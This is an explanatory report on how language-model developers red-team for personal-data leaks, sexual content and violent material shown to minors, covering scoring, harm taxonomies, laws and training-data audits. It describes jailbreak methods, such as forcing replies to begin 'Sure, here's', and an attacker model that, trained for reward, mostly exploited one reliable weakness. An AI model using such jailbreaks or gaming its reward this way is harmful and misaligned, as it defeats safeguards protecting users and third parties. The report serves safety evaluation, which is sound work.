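# How language-model developers choose which harms to test for: personal data leakage, sexual content and violent material shown to minors

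## Red teaming and the three harms

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can measure the weakness and fix it. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this before they release a model and often continue afterwards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the name to the US military, which formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for exercises in which they study a system from an attacker's side.

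Developers don't have time to test equally for every kind of harmful output a language model can produce, so they have to decide which harms to look for and how many tests each one gets. Three harms show how hard that decision is: leaks of personal data (information about an identifiable person, such as an address, a phone number or a medical detail); sexual content, including sexual content about children; and violent material shown to minors. These harms hurt different people, and a test that suits one can miss another.

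### The parts of a test

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025) describes red teaming as a controlled process that developers typically run on their own models. In every test, an *attacker*, either a person or another language model, sends a *prompt* to the *target*, the model or product under test. The prompt may be a single message or one step in a longer conversation. The target returns a *response*, and a *judge* labels that response harmful or harmless.

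*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function J(R; P), which equals 1 if response R counts as a success for the attacker on prompt P and 0 otherwise. The function includes the prompt because a response often means little alone. For example, "Yes, number 14" seems harmless until one knows that the prompt asked where a particular woman lives. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The attacker may ask for the forbidden content directly or use a *jailbreak*, a change to the prompt or the settings that gets round the model's training to refuse. One old jailbreak appends an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's".

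In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe an early experiment at the AI company DeepMind. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. They gave the attacker the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had half a million distinct questions. The chatbot answered them all. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 percent.

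The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The attacker was mostly exploiting one reliable weakness, so the higher figure describes a much smaller part of the chatbot's behaviour than the 3.7 percent does.

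### Scores and coverage

The usual summary of such a test is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that draw a harmful response. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Qᵢ)

Here D is the set of test prompts, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 when the model complies with harmful prompt Qᵢ and 0 otherwise. Developers often publish the *safe-response rate* instead, which is the share of test responses that do not break the developer's policy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5 models, labels this rate "not_unsafe" and uses language models to judge the responses. The two rates add up to 100 percent if each prompt gets one response and the judge applies the same standard.

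Developers usually sort their tests into *harm categories*, named classes of harmful output such as "sexual/minors" or "gore". *Coverage* means which categories a test programme includes and how many tests each one gets. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests, with one response to each:

| Harm category | Tests | Harmful responses | Attack success rate | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on committing crimes | 120 | 6 | 5% | 95% |
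| Sexual content | 60 | 3 | 5% | 95% |
| Personal data | 20 | 5 | 25% | 75% |
| Gore | 0 | – | no score | no score |
| All tests | 200 | 14 | 7% | 93% |

The model is five times as likely to fail on personal data as on anything else in the table, but the total of 93 percent barely reflects this because only a tenth of the tests covered personal data. If the developer had written 100 personal-data tests instead of 20, and the model had still failed a quarter of them, the total would have dropped to 88 percent for the same model. With only 20 tests, a single extra failure also moves the category's score by five points. Gore has no score because the developer ran no tests for it, so readers cannot tell from the total whether the model handles gore perfectly or produces it for anyone who asks.

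Even when a category has a score, it depends on how the tester counted. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries at each prompt and the other got one. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of working on any single try, it has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent, chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Judging errors also distort the scores. In one of their worked examples, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each system's responses. The measured attack success rates are still 60 percent and 46 percent on average, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more real failures on the other.

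A third problem, which affects tests for sexual content, is that some prompts labelled harmful are not. The same researchers examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps under "Adult Content". Answering it would not break any provider's rules on any reasonable reading. In some categories of that set, including Adult Content, the plain prompts "succeeded" 80 to 94 percent of the time without any jailbreak. These high rates are mostly the result of badly drawn categories rather than a dangerous model.

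### Who is hurt

Lin and colleagues note that some researchers sort risks by whether the target is the user, the model itself or a third party. Sorting the three harms this way shows how little they have in common.

A personal data leak hurts a third party who may never have used the system. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot sometimes gave out the real phone numbers of people and hospitals as its own contact details. The people who answer those numbers cannot see the conversation, so user complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens.

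Whom sexual content harms, if anyone, depends largely on whom it depicts. A story about invented adults, written for an adult who asked for it, may hurt nobody, and whether a chatbot should write it is largely a product decision. A sexual depiction of a real person who did not agree to it hurts that person. Sexual depictions of children, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), are a separate case because most countries make it a crime to produce or possess them, and OpenAI prohibits every user from sexualising anyone under 18.

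Violent material shown to minors hurts the reader. The same graphic battlefield scene can be acceptable in a conversation with an adult but a failure in one with a 13-year-old. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers' developmental needs differ from those of adults. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds written policies that other companies can use in their own filters, including separate policies for graphic violence, graphic sexual content, and romantic or violent roleplay.

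A judge needs different information for each harm because the victims differ. For gore, the verdict also depends on the reader's age, so J(R; P) is not enough.

| Harm | Who is hurt | What the judge must know beyond the text |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | A third party, often not a user | Whether the detail is real, and whether it was private |
| Sexual content | Nobody, a real person who did not consent, or a child | Whom the content depicts, whether that person agreed, and how old the reader is |
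| Violent material shown to minors | The reader | How old the reader is |

The distinction between a child as the *subject* of content and a child as the *user* is easily lost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers both. It mentions lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon over sexualised images of children created by Grok, a rival chatbot, where the user could be of any age. Its main story concerns a simulated 13-year-old using ChatGPT. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning nonprofit, judged 41 percent of ChatGPT's responses to its simulated children harmful, and 82 percent once its testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. These figures come from the group's own press release, and its research is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI, so they deserve some caution. The examples it gives are about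 self-harm and poisons, not gore.

A category called "sexual/minors" therefore covers sexual content about children. A model could score 100 percent on it and still write gore or explicit sex scenes for a 13-year-old who asked. A separate test, an *under-18 evaluation*, checks whether a model follows stricter rules when it has reason to think the user is a minor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October 2026 model update, covers users under 18 in a different section from its general set of challenging prompts.

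The other distinction is between depicting violence and helping someone commit it. A war novel may be full of gore, meaning graphic or gratuitous depictions of injury, without teaching anyone how to hurt people. Instructions for an attack can be unacceptable for readers of any age even if they contain no gore. The "illicit/violent" category in the GPT-5 report concerns this kind of help, so a good result there is not evidence about how the model handles gore. A score labelled only "violence" could refer to either.

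### Training data and users

Developers worry about each of these harms for two broad reasons, which call for different tests. The first is what the model absorbed in training. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which contain private details or abusive material, and a model can store passages and later reproduce them (*memorisation*). OpenAI filters its training data to reduce the amount of personal information and runs classifiers, programs that sort content into classes, to help keep out sexual material involving minors, but no filter catches everything in a collection that size.

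The other reason is who uses the model after release. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by a branch of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites a survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. If that share rises, more minors can come across violent material even if the model and its training data don't change. Leaks of memorised data are a concern mostly because of the training data, and gore mostly because of who the users are. Sexual content about children is a concern for both reasons, because the training data may have included abusive material and some users will ask for more of it.

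### The model and the product around it

People usually use a model through a product, where *system-level safeguards* (filters, classifiers and account settings) also affect the output. A model-level test sends prompts to the model alone, and a system-level test sends them to the whole product.

The choice matters a great deal for violent material shown to minors, because much of the protection lies outside the model. The Youth AI Safety Institute explains that ChatGPT for Teens is a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI switches these on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one setting that can make the chatbot more cautious with gore and violent roleplay. A test of the model alone would miss these protections and one way they can fail. When the institute's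 testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, the chatbot acknowledged it, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing.

System-level testing, by contrast, can miss weaknesses in the model that a good filter hides. Those weaknesses return when another company builds a product on the same model without the filter. Some safeguards against CSAM are also outside the model. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced a new tool for detecting it. Feffer and colleagues report that OpenAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, both recommended testing the model and the full system when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments.

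### One name for many practices

Definitions of red teaming are loose enough to cover almost any of this testing. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, calls red teaming an umbrella term and adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products".

Feffer and colleagues think the term "red teaming" covers too much. They compared six red-team exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what to test, who should do it or what to report. Some exercises lasted six or seven months before release; in others, members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The AI company Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), whereas three of the six exercises had no published examples of harmful output.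 None of the six led to a decision against release. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", though they grant that each exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues also criticize the choice of risks to test. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which people disagree, among which they include images with blood, and 19 dealt only with risks they consider unacceptable in any context, such as the disclosure of private information. They think this effort is misplaced. For gore, their argument is weaker than it looks, because the disagreement is largely about who is reading, and a tester can settle that by fixing the reader's age in advance. Their advice on reporting is harder to dispute. Testers short of time went back to whatever topic gave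 quick results, so harder topics could go entirely untested. Feffer and colleagues therefore want reports to name the significant risks that a team knowingly left untested. In the table of 200 tests above, that risk is gore.

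## How policies and laws define the categories

Before testing, a developer needs a *taxonomy*, an ordered list of harm categories with definitions. The list largely determines which harms the tests can find. A developer whose taxonomy omits gore, for example, has little reason to write tests for it.

Current taxonomies draw on older research papers that tried to predict what language models might do wrong, and on older rules for moderating text online. The personal data category comes mainly from the research papers, and the graphic violence category mainly from the moderation rules.

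### Research papers and moderation rules

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential early list of risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They drew on research, news reports and civil society groups to list 21 risks in six areas. Three concern personal data: leaking private information, correctly inferring it, and leaking or inferring sensitive information. The researchers trace leaks to private data in the training text and suggest removing it. None of the 21 risk titles mentions sexual content, gore or children. The researchers also left out risks that depend on a specific application, such as a chatbot for teenagers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risk lists, used a later version of the DeepMind list as the starting point for its own categories.

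OpenAI's moderation taxonomy had a narrower purpose. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, needed categories for a classifier that would flag undesired text in real traffic. They chose five: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Within two of these they set out the following grades:

| Grade | Sexual content | Violence |
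|---|---|---|
| 0 (allowed) | Non-erotic material, such as sex education | Neutral depictions in context |
| 1 | Erotic content showing nothing illegal | Threats or support for violence |
| 2 | Sexual acts that could be illegal in real life | Extremely graphic violence |
| 3 | Sexual content involving minors | – |

Markov and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for personal data, possibly because a classifier can't tell from the words alone whether an address is real or private. The violence scale is also a problem because it treats gore as more severe than threats, so a gruesome passage in a war novel ranks above a threat to kill a neighbour. Markov and colleagues note that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their rules but may be harmless in fiction. They also had trouble finding public examples of extremely graphic violence, so they had the language model GPT-3 write some.

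Meta's first Llama Guard, a language model that checks prompts and responses for harmful content, had a similar gap. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found no standard taxonomy to build on and wrote a sample one with six categories. This taxonomy combined violence and hate in one category and did not cover personal data.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, set out to create the missing standard. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes ten weeks of work in which the team reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They prioritised hazards that met at least one of three conditions: countries widely recognise the hazard as illegal, it poses heightened risks to society, or it poses heightened risks to individuals. Their example of a heightened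 risk to individuals is giving out sensitive, non-public information about private people.

This produced 13 categories, but the first version tested only seven and left privacy and sexual content for later. It simulated only adult users, although the researchers mention that children use some of these systems. They also suggest that models producing images, audio or video may need a "Graphic Violence" category, which implies that they did not see gore as a pressing problem in text.

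*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the full version, which tests 12 categories, including privacy and sexual content, and makes elections part of "specialized advice". Meta also adopted the MLCommons list for its Llama Guard filter, which is how the filter came to cover personal data. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the third version of the filter uses the 13 original hazards and adds one for abuse of code-running tools.

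### How AIR 2024 was built

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* started instead with what governments and companies had already restricted.

1. They collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They left out company policies that were too general to yield categories, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's.
2. They read every line, without help from language models, and grouped passages about the same risk. OpenAI's policy, for example, restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice, while Google's policy for its Gemma models restricted unlicensed professional practice, including accounting. The researchers treated the overlap as shared risks and made accounting a separate one.
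3. They made each specific risk a "level-4" category, then grouped these into broader categories at levels 3, 2 and 1.

The result has 314 specific risks:

| Level-1 category | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

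The number in the fourth row is large because the researchers paired every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, such as health or location data, which gave 72 risks. The same method gave 60 for discrimination. If a developer ran one test for each level-4 risk, 23 percent of the tests would cover privacy. With equal numbers of tests per category, AILuminate's single privacy category would get about 8 percent. The shares differ because the two lists are divided differently, not because the danger of leaks differs.

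AIR 2024 also shows which harms companies name in their policies. It groups the 16 company policies into 13 sets. All 13 cover privacy violations, and all except the Chinese company Baidu's user agreement cover child sexual abuse content. Only one, from the image-generation company Stability AI, specifically covers non-consensual nudity. In its 2024 usage policies, OpenAI dropped an earlier reference to depicting violence.

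These policies date from mid-2024 or earlier, and companies revise them often. They are mostly rules about what users may do. The researchers warn that a policy's coverage does not measure a company's safety work, and a company can forbid something in its terms without testing whether its model will produce it.

### The three harms side by side

The next table compares three of these taxonomies with the categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report from July 2026. The OpenAI row covers only the card's set of challenging prompts. The Llama Guard row uses the default definitions in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, but developers can replace them with their own.

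| Taxonomy | Personal data | Sexual content | Violence shown to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, from Ghosh and colleagues | One category | Three: sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | No category |
| Llama Guard, from Meta | One category | Three: sexual content, sex crimes, child exploitation | No category |
| AIR 2024 | Two level-3 categories, which combine into 72 risks | Four level-3 categories, including non-consensual nudity; child sexual abuse is separate | No level-3 category; "Depicting Violence" does not depend on age |
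| Challenging prompts, from OpenAI | No category | Two: "sexual" and "sexual/minors" | No category; "gore" does not depend on age |

Policies can use the same label for different rules. Under "Privacy", Meta prohibits sensitive personal information about private individuals, while Ghosh and colleagues prohibit non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, password or bank account number. A leaked diagnosis that embarrasses someone without threatening their security would break Meta's rule but could be allowed under Ghosh and colleagues' rule.

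For sexual content, all four taxonomies separate children from adults. They disagree more about adults who have not consented. AIR 2024 gives non-consensual nudity its own category. AILuminate includes sharing intimate images without consent under sex-related crimes, but that category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse a crime. An explicit story about a real woman fits more naturally under "sexual content", which Ghosh and colleagues call a *contextual* hazard because it is harmful in some products and acceptable in others. Testers may therefore switch that category off. A company making an adult fiction app could reasonably do so, but it would then lose the test most likely to catch that story.

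AILuminate does little to catch gore. A response may describe violent crimes as long as it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse them, and the guidance for judges allows more in fiction. These rules are sensible for adults, but they also mean a model could describe a mutilation in detail to a 13-year-old and still get a perfect score for "Violent Crimes".

Taxonomies of risks to children handle sexual and violent material better than general ones do. KORA's *Risk taxonomy* lists 26 risks for children who use text-based AI and plans to test each one by age group, beginning with ages 7 to 9. Its category "Violence & Physical Harm" includes graphic depictions that may normalise or encourage harm, and a separate category covers sexual material beyond a child's developmental readiness. The violence category also includes weapons and dangerous stunts, so a single score for it would not show how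 a model handles gore. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of filters for language models, has a category called "Harm to Minors", which could cover abuse of children, content unsuitable for them, or both.

### From "violence" to "gore"

In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" to distinguish it more clearly from requests for help with illegal violence. The test stayed the same, so earlier "violence" scores measure the same thing as "gore" scores.

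OpenAI defines gore narrowly, as graphic or gratuitously gory content. The definition leaves out violent roleplay, violent ideation and help in carrying out violence, which OpenAI covers in its test of "violent illicit behavior". This separation fixes a flaw in the old moderation scale, which ranked gore and threats together.

The narrow definition is a problem for under-18 evaluations, though. OpenAI's policies for teenagers treat violent roleplay as a separate concern, and a violent roleplay can be wrong for a 13-year-old without being gory or helping anyone commit a crime. A model could score well on both gore and violent illicit behaviour and still handle such roleplay badly. The gore score also doesn't reflect ChatGPT's extra protections for users who may be under 18, because OpenAI ran the challenging prompts without system-level safeguards.

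### Duties to test and duties to prevent

Some laws require developers to test for a harm, while others require them to prevent it and let them decide how to check that they have. Laws of the second kind still encourage testing, since a company can hardly show that it took reasonable care if it never tested, but they don't specify how many tests to run or what counts as a failure.

China has the most explicit testing rules among the governments covered in AIR 2024. Its measures for generative AI services and the accompanying standard require red teaming and set minimum requirements for the test data and acceptable levels of risk. The standard lists 31 risks that companies must mitigate.

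Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives them a way to show that they comply. *BELLS-O* lists the code's four systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Personal data leaks, sexual content and gore are not among them, so the EU's clearest requirement to red-team models directs effort mainly towards other harms.

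The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, puts pressure on developers to test for personal data leaks. Article 32 requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, although it has no provisions specific to language models. Under a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, must show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The board counts tests against extraction attacks as evidence, which gives developers a reason to run such tests even though the opinion doesn't require them.

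For the United States, AIR 2024 relied on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which would have required developers of the largest models to take measures including red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST's AI 600-1, published in July 2024, is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. The 12 risks it lists include data privacy; "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content"; and "dangerous, violent, or hateful content". The guide recommends red teaming but does not require private companies to do it.

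California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires operators to prevent certain outputs. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, but this duty does not cover gore.

British and Australian rules come closest to treating a minor's exposure to violence as a category. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lists graphic depictions of serious injury as content harmful to children, and it requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risk to them and protect them. The assessment does not have to include adversarial testing of a model. Parliament wrote the act for search engines and services where users share content, which left it unclear whether the act covers some stand-alone chatbots. In Australia,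 the online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that restrict children's access to pornography and high-impact violence. The codes, which also cover AI companion chatbots, were due to take effect in March 2026.

Privacy has the broadest legal backing of the three harms. AIR 2024 found privacy violations in the rules of the EU, the US and China, but the categories common to all three don't include sexual content or depictions of violence. It also found that government rules named fewer risks than company policies did. The AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven of the 45 level-3 categories. A developer who based tests only on binding law would have had a strong reason to include personal data and a much weaker one to include gore.

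### Comparable scores and unlisted harms

Supporters of fixed taxonomies want results that people can compare. Differing categories made comparison difficult when Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard against other filters. Llama Guard had a category for guns and illegal weapons, but Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, did not. They point out that even taxonomies with the same categories can differ over what to allow within each one. MLCommons therefore fixes the definitions of its categories as well as their names. A shared taxonomy also lets testers change one thing at a time. MLCommons kept AILuminate's categories and grading for its jailbreak benchmark, which measures how far a system's safety drops under attack.

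Critics worry that lists of harms leave some out. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues compared three leading test sets with AIR 2024's 45 level-3 categories. The broadest covered 71 percent, and none covered non-consensual nudity, so a developer could have tested its models on all three without learning anything about that harm. Weidinger and colleagues had expected such omissions and called their taxonomy a snapshot that would need updating. The number of published risks has kept growing since, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that a single update added about 200 risk categories, taking the total above 1,700.

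Longer lists are only a partial answer. AIR 2024 argues that many taxonomies with fewer than 50 categories need more detail, because two policies can share a broad heading but differ on everything under it. The *BELLS-O* team rejected taxonomies with more than 50 categories as too granular for its purposes and settled on 11. The right length depends partly on how many tests a developer can run. With 200 tests, each aimed at one risk, at least 114 of AIR 2024's 314 risks would go untested.

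The argument for comparability is strongest when a developer tracks one narrowly defined harm from model to model. It is much weaker for comparisons between developers, as the two definitions of privacy show, and it is not a reason to stop looking for new harms. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes another approach, in which red teamers create their own categories and researchers standardise them afterwards.

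A developer can keep a fixed list of harms and still leave room for unexpected ones. The 20 tags for Anthropic's 2022 red-team attacks, reproduced in Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, include "Soliciting personally identifiable information", "Adult content", "Child abuse" and "Other". If many of the attacks tagged "Other" resemble one another, they could form a new category.

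## Audits of training data

A taxonomy lists harms for a developer to consider but doesn't show which ones a particular model is likely to produce. Researchers look for clues by auditing the text and images that models learn from. They search a dataset for personal details, abusive images or other harmful material and count what they find.

Most of the datasets that auditors examine derive from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. These datasets are too large to read in full, so auditors either take a random sample or search for something specific. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common something is but can miss rare material. A targeted search can find such material, but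 only the kinds the auditor knew to look for.

### Personal data

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion web images with captions. They randomly sampled 12.8 million of these (0.1 percent), but about a fifth of the image links no longer worked. Software read any text in the images. Keyword searches and a detection tool then flagged possible personal data. The researchers checked flagged items by hand, which mattered because the tool often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

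They found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The researchers also estimated how many CVs the dataset contains. Their keyword search of a sample produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of these, they found the same person online, usually on LinkedIn. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this suggests a total of about 168,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably much higher, because the search was mainly in English and the researchers left out anyone they could not find online.

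CommonPool's creators had tried to blur every face automatically. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and checked the 1,445 in which only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people, which implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. This estimate excludes faces that both detectors missed. Most of the faces were tiny, so many of these people would be hard to recognise.

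These counts come from images and captions, and a text dataset could look different. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) examines the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual text collection whose creators replace email addresses with placeholders. The placeholders appeared in 3.74 percent of sampled documents, while only 0.009 percent still contained a real email address. The email filter did well, but 0.009 percent would still amount to 450,000 documents if the Slovak rate held across all five billion in FineWeb2. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, also warns that names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb2 because the filter covers only email and IP addresses.

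The CVs are probably the most useful of these findings for a developer writing personal-data tests. Of the 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address, and some included referees' contact details or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Tests that ask for a private person's address or phone number therefore reflect web data better than a set that mostly asks for social security numbers.

### Child sexual abuse material

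The best-known search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data examined LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion image links that the nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating the dataset after a tip from another researcher.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied largely on hash matching. A program reduces each image to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations have catalogued, so nobody has to look at the image. Thiel also used classifiers and a search for images similar to known ones, both of which can find uncatalogued material. He identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM.

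That is about one link in 5.8 million. A random sample of LAION-5B as large as the CommonPool sample would have contained about two such links on average, and the auditors could easily have missed both. Auditors can estimate the number of CVs in a dataset by sampling, but sampling is nearly useless for material this rare.

Thiel checked only part of LAION-5B, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) suggested that thousands more abuse images were likely. LAION disputes this. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and compared it with 16.2 million hashes, mostly from British and Canadian child-protection groups. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), which announced a cleaned version, reported removing 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead.

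The count is an upper bound only for images that those groups had catalogued by July 2024. Thiel's search had found new candidates that outside parties then confirmed, so the catalogues he started with were incomplete. LAION also removed about 65 million samples that combined suspicious keywords with a high score from a classifier for unsafe images, and these may have included some uncatalogued abuse material. These removals do not change copies of the dataset that people had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the images, which makes such a dataset hard to clean or withdraw.

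NudeNet, a smaller dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors, had a much higher rate. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors, or about one in 1,000. The centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so this is also an undercount. The finding is a problem for developers because some of the classifiers they use to filter other datasets are built on such data.

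Amazon has published a count of CSAM found in its own training data, which companies rarely do. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon wrote that its scans of public web data had flagged 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM in 2025. It removed them all before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, so 99.6 percent were false alarms. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published before this correction, counts more than 12,000 other reports of CSAM in AI training data that year. Amazon scanned only for known material and did not say how much data it had scanned, so its confirmed count cannot be converted to a rate or compared with LAION's.

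### Sexual and violent text

Adult sexual text is common enough that auditors can find it by sampling web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label pages as safe, "topical" or "toxic". For example, a news report about a riot is topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic.

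| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, toxic | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Sexual, topical | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The figure of 2.2 percent agrees with an older study, cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues, that found sexually explicit content on about 2 percent of Common Crawl pages. C4 and FineWeb have less sexually explicit content, partly because their creators filter out pages containing certain sexual or hateful keywords. Most of the toxic sexual material in Common Crawl was explicit pornography, while the filtered collections had more material that keyword filters miss, such as racy descriptions of people.

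Filtering did not reduce the share of toxic hate and violence, and the topical share more than doubled. Mendu and colleagues attribute this increase to quality filters that remove shopping pages, leaving proportionally more news, law and health content.

The figures for violence are less reliable than those for sexual content. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o identified 87 percent of the toxic sexual pages but only 61 percent of those with toxic hate and violence. The missed pages suggest an undercount, but 27 percent of the pages it flagged for toxic hate and violence were false alarms. That share would probably be higher on ordinary web pages, where real cases are rarer, so the false alarms could offset the missed pages or even produce an overcount.

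The table also has no row for gore. A gruesome horror story promotes neither hatred nor terrorism, so the 0.2 to 0.3 percent is not an estimate of how much graphic violence is in the training data. A full-text index could help auditors measure that. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built one for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 in four languages, and most searches took milliseconds. An auditor could search the whole collection for words describing injuries, but would still have to separate horror stories from surgical manuals.

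### What developers disclose

Outsiders could run most of these audits because the datasets were public. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't release their training data, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies say about it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a form that the EU's AI Act requires. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images. Common Crawl is the only large public dataset it names. OpenAI says it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information and that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers.

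OpenAI does not say how much material any filter removed, how often the filters fail, what counts as personal information or whose hashes it uses. It says only that its measures "may include" the methods it lists, so it may not have used all of them. The description is vague partly because the form requires only a "general description" of the measures against illegal content. Gore and adult sexual text are mostly legal, so that requirement does not cover them, and OpenAI says only that it filters text for "quality and safety". Its GPT-5.6 report also gives no figures for its filters, and the report's description of the training data does not mention violence.

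*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of how much developers reveal about training data, uses a checklist that includes the mix of subject areas, third-party access and enough detail for outsiders to replicate the dataset. The Astra summary would do badly on these points because it lists types of website without their shares, and nobody could rebuild the dataset from it.

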